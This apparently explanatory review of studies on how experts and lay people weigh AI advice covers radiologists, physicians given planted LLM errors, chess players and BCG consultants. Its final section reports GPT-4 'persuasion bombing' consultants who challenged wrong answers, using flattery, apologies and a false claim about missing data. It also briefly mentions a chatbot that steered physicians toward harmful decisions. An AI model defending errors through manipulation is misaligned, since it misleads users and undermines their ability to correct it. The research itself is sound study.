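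People can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people and still give it too little weight. In another test, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. They put the best weight at 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's, where 1 means adopting the advice completely. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

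Their fourth experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts for their jobs more often. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western country imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain triggering its exit from the EU by July 2017. Everyone then received the same advice, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to people. The online workers gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight in either case, so they were not discounting it because of a particular dislike of algorithms.

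Logg and colleagues concluded that discounting the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the lay people did better than the professionals with algorithmic advice. The conclusion rests on three events, and the advice was poor on one of them. It gave cyber sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on 29 December 2016. Forecasters score such estimates with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident error. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, an average of 0.68. Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.50. Experts who ignored the advice on sanctions were right to do so, whatever their reasons, and different outcomes that winter could have considerably changed how much accuracy the professionals lost.

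The evidence that professionals adjusted less to the advice is stronger than the evidence that they should have adjusted more. But the groups differed in more than expertise. For example, all but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average.

### Radiologists who underused a better reader

To show that experts give an AI too little weight, researchers need to know how accurate the experts and the AI are on the same cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 227 professional radiologists and an AI reading chest X-rays. The AI, a 2019 image classifier, gave a probability for each disease. It matched the consensus of five senior specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did, and an ideal combination of human and AI predictions would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.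 Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

They hadn't ignored it. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds of disease are a weighted sum:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the strength of the AI's evidence.

A radiologist who combined independent evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose the radiologist thinks disease is 20% likely and the AI's output is nine times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one. Weights of 1 would raise the odds of disease from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%, but the estimated weights raise it to only 34%.

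Underweighting the AI's advice could not by itself have made the radiologists less accurate, because even a small move in the right direction is an improvement. AI help reduced accuracy in some cases because the radiologists also treated everything the AI reported as new information, when they had already taken some of it into account from the same X-ray. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although under the model, a radiologist who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them. AI help therefore improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

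The radiologists' caution was a poor filter for AI advice. They discounted the most informative predictions and were still misled by uncertain ones. Simply persuading them to trust the AI more would probably have made the double counting worse. However, the experiment had no lay group, so it can't show whether radiologists underuse AI more than other people would.

About half of the radiologists did improve. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data to see who gained. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more, by about 0.7 points. Both differences are large relative to the average gain, which was only 0.5 points on Martin's measure. Caplin,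 Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had found the same two patterns in a controlled experiment outside medicine. The calibration result suggests that experts who know how often they are right are better at judging when to discount AI advice. Among radiologists, though, it is the less secure of the two results, because it loses statistical significance when Martin measures calibration in a different way.

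### Distrust that did not change the diagnosis

Radiologists who say that AI advice is poor may still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told half the participants that the suggestions came from an AI and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

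The radiologists, who were the more expert group, rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, whether it was right or wrong. The other physicians showed no clear difference. The radiologists also distinguished better between right and wrong advice in their ratings, which dropped by roughly a full point when the advice was wrong, compared with 0.4 points among the other physicians.

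The stated source of the advice made no detectable difference to the diagnoses. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Nobody diagnosed without advice, so this gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Still, the radiologists' lower opinion of AI did not protect them from wrong advice attributed to it.

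Gaube and colleagues also identified physicians who seemed especially susceptible. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. These shares imply that radiologists went wrong on about half of such cases and the others on about 62%, a modest advantage for expertise. They are weaker evidence that some radiologists are gullible and others immune, because if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, a quarter would get both cases wrong and a quarter both right by chance.

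### The same information from a test strip and from an AI

The Logg and Gaube teams ran their experiments before chatbots were common, and doctors might since have grown used to AI. More recent evidence from Denmark suggests that many have not. For *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 primary care physicians in late 2025 to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in fictitious patients, before and after seeing a test result. Half the design used a dipstick, a paper strip dipped in urine, and the other half used a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The researchers told physicians that either test would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of healthy patients.

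Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points after an AI result, or 41% less. Much of the difference arose because about 34% of physicians largely ignored the AI, compared with 7% who ignored the dipstick.

Overlap between the AI's information and the case description probably doesn't explain why physicians discounted the AI's advice. The AI used the patient's medical history, and the description included other illnesses and current prescriptions. But any overlap should have weakened positive and negative results alike, and physicians responded about as much as they should have to a positive AI result but too little to a negative one. At the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians allowed for this with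 the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Later in the survey, they saw both results together, and some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians updated almost as much as the ones who believed the two results were independent. Since they mostly overlooked the overlap even when told about it, physicians are unlikely to have been correcting for it unprompted.

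The doctors who ignored the AI also didn't seem to know more than the others. Their clinics used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing were similar. These are crude measures of medical knowledge, but they suggest that the doctors discounted the advice because it came from an AI, and that any special ability to do without it played little part.

### Advice from language models

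The Danish tool gave only a positive or negative result. A language model can also give reasons, which could make people less likely to discount its advice just because it comes from an AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of participants wanted it from a human expert rather than an AI. Among those who read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's side by side, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when told who wrote each, compared with 46.3% when not told.

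These participants were members of the public. In a pilot, a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose between the two texts without knowing who had written them. They picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, which is too close to half to establish a preference. These experts apparently had no strong objection to the content. But they were asked which advice was more useful to a letter writer, and a person can find advice useful without changing their own mind.

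Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured whether people accepted a language model's advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, acceptance declined as the decisions went on, and errors by the AI can't explain the decline.

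Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgment. In a second version of the task, the AI gave no advice on a randomly chosen subset of decisions. Self-described experts then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people who rated their knowledge low tended to accept less. The advice was equally good in both versions, so the experts' acceptance depended partly on how often they received it.

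This is evidence that experts discount AI advice regardless of its quality, with two qualifications. First, their expertise was self-reported, and in the puzzle experiments of Jones and colleagues, people's ratings of their own study barely predicted who would answer correctly. Second, because the AI was never wrong, participants had no chance to show that they could spot its errors.

### Whether experts discount more where they know more

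Experts seem to discount advice whether or not it is right. The security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and the Danish physicians responded to the name of the source. Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

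An experiment with human advisers comes closest to a direct test because it measured both people's skill and the quality of the advice they received. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) had 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon judge who was ahead in a position and by how much, choosing among four answers. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could revise their own. The adviser was either an International Master who was right 75% of the time or a casual player who was right 15% of the time.

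When players did not know which adviser they had, the stronger half kept their own answer in 80% of disagreements and the weaker half in 64%. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad by looking at it. Players therefore seem to have discounted good and bad advice alike, and the stronger players did so more, but they had reason to because they had much less to gain by switching. An adviser who was equally likely to be the master or the amateur would be right 45% of the time on average, while the stronger players were right 42% of the time on their own and the weaker ones 31%.

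Once players knew who was advising them, both groups became selective. Stronger players adopted the master's answer in 42.5% of disagreements and the amateur's in 9.5%, compared with 39.2% and 14.0% for weaker players. The stronger players distinguished between the two advisers slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Both groups still followed the master far too rarely.

Defenders of expert judgement can argue that experts discount advice most on the questions they know best, and that this protects them even if they never examine an argument. The reasoning is sound, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-choice questions, while an expert is right on 95% of familiar questions and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and their errors are independent. The expert always keeps their own answer on familiar questions and always adopts the AI's on unfamiliar ones.

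| Per 100 questions of each kind | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | 19 | 11 |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 4 | 36 |
| What the expert does | Keeps own answer | Adopts the AI's |

Across both kinds of question, this expert rejects 19 of the 30 wrong answers and accepts 36 of the 40 right ones. To resist selectively like this, the expert only needs to know which topics they know. But this gives no protection on unfamiliar questions, where the expert accepts all 11 wrong answers.

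Kahn and colleagues found some evidence that training improves how people use advice. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with a similar group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. But West Point teaches its cadets about AI as well as war, so the result may be due more to their familiarity with AI than to their military expertise. Cadets are also still students, without the long experience that might lead an officer to dismiss advice.

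### The data that would settle it

An expert's average weight on advice doesn't show whether the expert relies on advice more when it is more useful. Suppose an expert has a standard error of 5 on familiar questions and 20 on unfamiliar ones, and receives independent advice with a standard error of 10. The best weight on the advice is 0.2 for familiar questions and 0.8 for unfamiliar ones. If there are equal numbers of each, an expert who always gives the advice a weight of 0.5 has the same average weight, but has error variances of about 31 and 125 instead of the 20 and 80 that the best weights give.

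A decisive experiment would therefore need questions both inside and outside the experts' field. Like any study of protection, it would also need a lay group, estimates made before participants see the advice, and a mix of right and wrong advice. From those first estimates, researchers could work out how accurate each group was on each kind of question and how far its errors overlapped with the AI's, and therefore how much weight the advice deserved. Agarwal and colleagues did much of this for radiologists, but only inside their field and without a lay group. Logg and colleagues asked professionals questions inside and outside their field, but the test they report pools all four questions.

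If experts discount AI advice indiscriminately, they will give it about the same low weight outside their field as inside it. If they discount it only where they know more, they will give it more weight outside their field, about as much as lay people who are equally inaccurate there. Neither result would show whether experts can recognise a wrong argument. To test that, researchers would have to compare how experts respond to right and wrong advice within their field that is equally far from their first estimate, because wrong advice is usually further away and experts may reject it for that reason alone. They would also have to show some participants only the AI's answer and others its full argument. If expertise helps people judge arguments, reading the full argument should widen the gap between the weight given to right and wrong advice, and should widen it more for experts than for lay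 people.

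## Clinicians who follow wrong AI recommendations

Clinicians who give AI advice too little weight on average can still follow it when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, ten studies reported over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the AI make a mistake. A study can find over-reliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong and the researchers look at those cases separately, so the count of ten doesn't show that over-reliance is rare.

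### Planted errors in a trial of AI-trained physicians

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources, but did not have to. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

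For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a leading diagnosis and up to three next steps. Under the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), partly correct answers received partial credit. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
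|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These gaps understate the harm per error, because the averages include three cases where both groups had unaltered recommendations. If the planted errors did no damage on those cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was twice as large, at 28 points for the reasoning score and about 37 for the leading diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If the errors affected only those people, the gap in leading diagnosis among them on the flawed cases was about 52 points.

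The wrong recommendations also seem to have led physicians to incorrect diagnoses more than to reasonable alternatives. According to MedPath's copy of the trial record, the best diagnosis earned full marks, a clinically reasonable alternative earned half and an incorrect diagnosis earned none. If every answer had earned either full marks or none, an average of 76.1% would imply a standard deviation of 42.6 points. The actual standard deviation was 42.5, so very few answers can have earned half marks.

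The trial was small, with 22 physicians in each group instead of the planned 25, but the gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. A bigger limitation is that no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none. If correct advice from ChatGPT raised scores by more than 14 points, the physicians who saw the planted errors would still have scored higher overall than they would have without AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included a group restricted to conventional resources, but a baseline from American physicians may not hold for doctors in Pakistan.

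Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that predictions from a deliberately biased model made American hospital clinicians less accurate than they had been without AI. Showing some of the clinicians explanations that could have exposed the bias did not clearly help. Wrong advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than no advice, though the trial in Pakistan did not establish that it did so there.

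The trial also had no lay group and no group of physicians without the AI course. The physicians might have resisted the errors far better than patients would have, and the course might have prevented some mistakes. The results show only that neither medical training nor 20 hours of AI training was enough to prevent substantial harm.

### Whether the harm is specific to AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?*, object that any inaccurate information would have this effect. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reach a wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, the trial shows that doctors use the information they are given, as they normally should.

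One way to test the objection is to keep the advice the same and change its stated source. Gaube and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, and the stated source made no detectable difference to the diagnoses. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the source was an AI or a human specialist. The Danish physicians in the study by Huang and colleagues gave an AI's result less weight than a dipstick result with the same stated accuracy, so an AI's errors might even do less harm than errors from a familiar source.

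These results support the objection as far as the source of an error is concerned, but the way an error is presented also affects how harmful it is. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images with an AI's predictions, and two of the predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when the AI gave only its prediction and confidence, and by 21.1 points when a language model also explained the prediction in words.

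Correct predictions also helped more with explanations, raising accuracy by 13.4 points instead of 8.6. Fluent text therefore seems to have made lay people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as a plausible concern that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The skin experiment supports that concern for lay people, though it does not show that explanations affect doctors the same way.

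The objection is stronger when it comes to calling the effect automation bias. Automation bias is a failure of scrutiny, but Qazi and colleagues measured only diagnoses. A physician who checked a wrong recommendation carefully and found it convincing would get the same score as one who copied it. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording what physicians looked up and how long they spent on each case. They could also add a group that saw the same errors in a colleague's notes. If that group did equally badly, the harm would come from wrong information in general, and a remedy aimed only at trust in machines would leave much of it unaddressed.

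Even so, the objection does little to reassure anyone who relies on physicians to catch an AI's errors. The physicians had other references, could ignore the recommendations and had practised evaluating AI output. These safeguards did not prevent the effect, whatever it should be called, which helps explain why researchers later tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

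### When outcomes contradict the AI

In two experiments with 223 physicians, Vinas and colleagues found that physicians often didn't notice an AI's error even after seeing that patients didn't respond as it predicted. In the first, 105 physicians gave an effective drug more often to patients whom the AI had wrongly labeled as highly sensitive to it. The second repeated the task with 118 other physicians and a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. In both, physicians learned after each of the 60 patients whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, once for the patients labeled highly sensitive and once for the others.

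| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians who followed the AI's labels created evidence that seemed to confirm them. The recovery rate was 70% with the drug and 20% without it. At the average treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, entirely because physicians treated more of the first group. Anyone who compared the two groups' recovery rates without accounting for treatment would have concluded that the AI was right.

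The second experiment did not have this trap, because treatment made no difference to recovery, yet physicians still rated the useless drug well above zero. They may have paid too little attention to the untreated patients. They may also have taken the question to mean how often treated patients recovered, in which case 67.6 would be close to the true figure of 70. Neither explanation accounts for the 20-point gap in ratings between the two labels, since treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. The labels seem to have affected what physicians concluded from the same recovery rates.

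Patient outcomes are much weaker feedback than the correct answers that some participants received in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues. Physicians can't tell from one patient's recovery whether an AI's label was right, because some patients recover without the drug and others don't recover with it. They have to compare recovery rates across many patients, including patients they chose not to treat.

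In the first experiment, physicians who rated the system as more reliable, or who had more positive attitudes to AI in general, were not measurably more influenced by its labels. So a hospital could not have identified the physicians most influenced by the labels by asking who trusted the system.

Following the labels may have been reasonable, at least at first. Vinas and colleagues point out that the disease and drug were fictitious, so physicians had no prior knowledge to check the AI against, and that doctors normally work with classification systems that others have tested. The experiments therefore tested whether general medical training helps people learn from contradictory evidence, not whether a specialist resists false advice about a familiar disease. This defence is weaker for the final ratings than for the decision to treat some patients more than others. After 60 patients, physicians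 in the second experiment had seen enough to doubt that the drug worked. On average, they had left 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and those patients did as well as the ones who received the drug.

### How a suggestion can displace a diagnosis

Suppose a patient has sudden breathlessness and chest pain from a blood clot in the lung, but an AI suggests pneumonia. A physician who would have considered a clot without the AI could come to miss it through several steps, and researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others.

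A long run of good AI suggestions may make physicians less watchful. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, calls this automation complacency and warns that clinicians may fail to catch an AI's few errors when it is usually right. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) began with such a run, but all the radiologists saw it, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to later mistakes. In the puzzle experiments, a perfect record made an AI more persuasive when participants received feedback, but those participants were not clinicians.

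In a second study, Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first. The researchers counted physicians as "deferential" if they were correct only on cases where the AI was also correct. Among those who saw a language model's explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. That is a difference of only about four people, because the study divided its physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each. Once everyone had seen the same information, final accuracy was similar in both orders.

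A physician who has read a plausible answer may stop looking for others, which AHRQ calls functional fixedness. This is a reasonable explanation for the results in Pakistan, where physicians had to list three possible diagnoses, but the total score does not show whether it happened. A physician could have lost points by leaving the right diagnosis off the list or by listing it and choosing another. Counting how often the right diagnosis was listed but not chosen would distinguish the two errors.

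The suggestion can also change which evidence the physician collects. Someone who already suspects pneumonia may order a chest X-ray instead of the scan that would reveal a clot. Vinas and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their physicians treated the two groups of patients at different rates, which gave them lopsided evidence about the drug. Physicians who treated more of the "barely sensitive" patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group. This is only a correlation, and they may have treated more of those patients because they already thought the drug worked for them.

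Physicians then have to interpret ambiguous findings. A slight shadow on an X-ray might seem to confirm pneumonia when the physician expects it. In one of the skin cases that Xu and colleagues describe, the AI misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The language model's explanation listed the mole's irregular features, including its asymmetry, as signs of cancer. A reader who checked the image would have found those features. Lay people became less accurate when they read explanations for wrong predictions, but the experiment did not record whether they saw the image differently or just trusted the text more.

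Most of the evidence is about the last step, the physician's final choice. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. In signal detection notation, H was greater than 1 − F, so the threshold c was below zero, which means the physicians leaned toward accepting suggestions. Berger and colleagues found that people leaned toward rejecting suggestions when they first committed to an answer and an AI then suggested a different one. Having already recorded an answer may therefore partly explain why people are reluctant to switch.

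Qazi and colleagues did not record physicians' diagnoses before showing them the AI's recommendation, so even a clearly wrong final choice doesn't prove that the AI changed a physician's mind. A physician who had no idea what was wrong and adopted the AI's error counts the same as one who had suspected the right disease and abandoned it. The physician with no idea lost little by following the AI, but the one who had suspected the right disease would have been better off without it.

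None of these experiments followed the same clinicians from first impression to final diagnosis, so the full sequence remains a hypothesis. It also may not hold in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes by physicians who had none.

### How much seniority helps

If this sequence is roughly right, experience could help at several points. A senior physician is more likely to think of the clot before reading the suggestion and to know which findings don't fit pneumonia. Dratsch and colleagues tested the overall effect by comparing radiologists at three levels of experience. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The first two columns of figures below show the results, as reported in *Augmentation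 or erosion?*

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy alone | Estimated switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 60% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 37% |

Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. For very experienced radiologists the drop was 37 points, about two fifths smaller. The drop for moderately experienced radiologists was only about 6% smaller than for inexperienced ones, so a few extra years of practice may offer little protection. The exact figures are uncertain because the 27 radiologists were divided into three small groups.

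The last two columns are estimates, because the radiologists did not rate the images without suggestions. They come from the formula used earlier for the puzzle conversations,

final accuracy = (1 − y)p + yq,

where p is accuracy alone, y the switching rate and q the share of suggestions that are right. With right suggestions, q is 1 and accuracy is (1 − y)p + y. With wrong ones, q is 0 and accuracy is (1 − y)p. Subtracting the second from the first leaves y, and p follows from either equation. The calculation assumes that the two sets of images were equally difficult and that readers switched as readily to wrong suggestions as to right ones.

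On these estimates, senior readers did better after wrong suggestions because they were more often right to begin with and because they switched less often. Each accounts for about half of their 26-point advantage over inexperienced readers. Neither requires an ability to recognise a bad suggestion, since the formula uses the same switching rate for right and wrong suggestions within each group. The radiologists may have had that ability, but the experiment doesn't show it. They also saw only a suggested category, with no argument to examine.

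Xu and colleagues are more favourable about experience. In their study of 153 primary care physicians, the AI's wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation the AI gave. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall" that weakens when the AI answers first.

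But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Members of the public only had to choose between melanoma and a harmless mole, and 70% of their unaided answers were correct. The physicians had to name the disease in a photograph from hundreds of possibilities, and their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong predictions with a language model's explanation lowered the public's accuracy by 21 percentage points, or about 30% of its unaided level. The same proportional drop for physicians would be only about 3.5 points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions on average, so the study could easily have missed a drop of that size. Its results are compatible with physicians strongly resisting the wrong predictions or being misled as easily as the public.

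The answer format could also have hidden physicians' acceptance of wrong suggestions. Physicians could enter three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without removing their own. With AI help, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the three rose by 43.5 percentage points, about twice the rise in the share with the correct diagnosis listed first, so many physicians probably added the AI's answer lower on the list. If they did the same with wrong answers, their accuracy would not have fallen, but their lists would have contained more errors. In a clinic, an extra wrong diagnosis can lead to unnecessary tests even when the correct one is listed too.

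A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because the students did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and a larger share of them were deferential. But the study's definition of deference doesn't separate reliance on the AI from lack of knowledge. A student who ignores the AI but doesn't know the diseases in the cases it gets wrong will also get those cases wrong, and may count as deferential. Since students know less than physicians, more of them would meet the definition even if both groups followed the AI equally often. A fairer comparison would count how often people in each group changed a correct first answer to follow a wrong suggestion.

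Radiologists did modestly better than other physicians when Gaube and colleagues gave both groups wrong advice. This also suggests partial protection, though this comparison is between specialties, not between senior and junior doctors.

Experience may help less when the AI can hold a conversation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues found that clinical experience did not clearly protect 225 physicians whom a chatbot steered toward harmful decisions.

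Seniority therefore seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI suggestions without removing it, and the best evidence comes from AI suggestions that were simple labels. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers misrated about 80 of every 100 images, and very experienced readers about 55. A hospital that had its most senior radiologists check the AI's output would prevent many errors, but on these figures more than half of the wrong suggestions would still end in a wrong rating.

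## Consultants and analysts who question the AI directly

Professionals who doubt a chatbot's answer can ask for its reasons, point out a mistake or argue back, whereas doctors who doubt a risk score can only accept or ignore it. Someone who knows the field should be able to expose a bad answer by questioning the chatbot. The most detailed evidence on whether this happens comes from a 2023 experiment at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), conducted when GPT-4 was the most capable model available.

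### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants. About half worked on product-design tasks that suited GPT-4, and it made their work better and faster. The other 373 had up to an hour to advise the head of a fictitious clothing company on which of three brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the consultants needed details from the interviews to interpret it. The researchers and BCG designed this case so that consultants would usually solve it but GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

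| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training lasted about 30 minutes. BCG says it taught consultants how to prompt GPT-4, showed them an example of its reasoning going wrong and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem. The trained group still did worse than the untrained one. The gap could be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of the training to 22 points against it, but that range makes it unlikely that the training helped much. BCG suggests that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool, which would fit with the trained group also being the fastest.

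If GPT-4 always argued for the wrong brand, the formula used earlier for the puzzle conversations implies that it persuaded 16% of consultants without training, and 29% with it, to abandon a right answer. Both figures are well below the 48% of students who gave up a confident, correct answer in the puzzle experiment without feedback. The comparison is loose because the consultants had the evidence in front of them, and some may have prompted GPT-4 until it reached the right answer.

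Skill protected the consultants only partly. They had all first solved a similar case without AI. Performance was 23% lower among those who used GPT-4 than in the group without it. Among those who had done best on the first case, it was still 17% lower. The consultants were all fairly junior, with up to four years of work experience on average, and there was no lay group, so the experiment can't show how partners or members of the public would have done.

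The graders who scored the memos for coherence did not know which brand was right. After adjustment for other differences between the consultants, wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while memos written without it scored 5.3 if wrong and 6.0 if right. Only about 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

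### What GPT-4 replied when consultants challenged it

BCG reports that many participants accepted GPT-4's wrong output at face value, but some questioned it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by Randazzo and colleagues on 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while working on a clothing-brand case. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in the replies. Ferrazzi and Smith, summarising the paper in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, write that the more the consultants checked facts, exposed flaws or pushed back, the more intensely GPT-4 argued for its earlier answer. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

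The researchers describe an escalation in three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of tactics, which the researchers sorted into the classical categories of ethos (appeals to credibility), logos (appeals to logic) and pathos (appeals to emotion). One reply quoted under ethos apologised "for the confusion", then said the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

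An invented exchange shows how these tactics can work together. Suppose GPT-4 recommends brand A because its revenue grew fastest, at 8% a year, compared with 6% for brand B. The consultant checks the spreadsheet and finds that A grew by only 5%. GPT-4 apologises, corrects the figure, adds an unrequested table of profit margins and recommends A again. The consultant then points out an inconsistency, since GPT-4 recommended A for its growth but B grew faster. GPT-4 replies, "You are correct in your assessment" (a phrase from the real transcripts), and argues that A's loyal customers make it the better long-term investment. When the consultant disagrees outright and proposes B, GPT-4 praises the suggestion, lists B's risks and describes what "we" could achieve with A.

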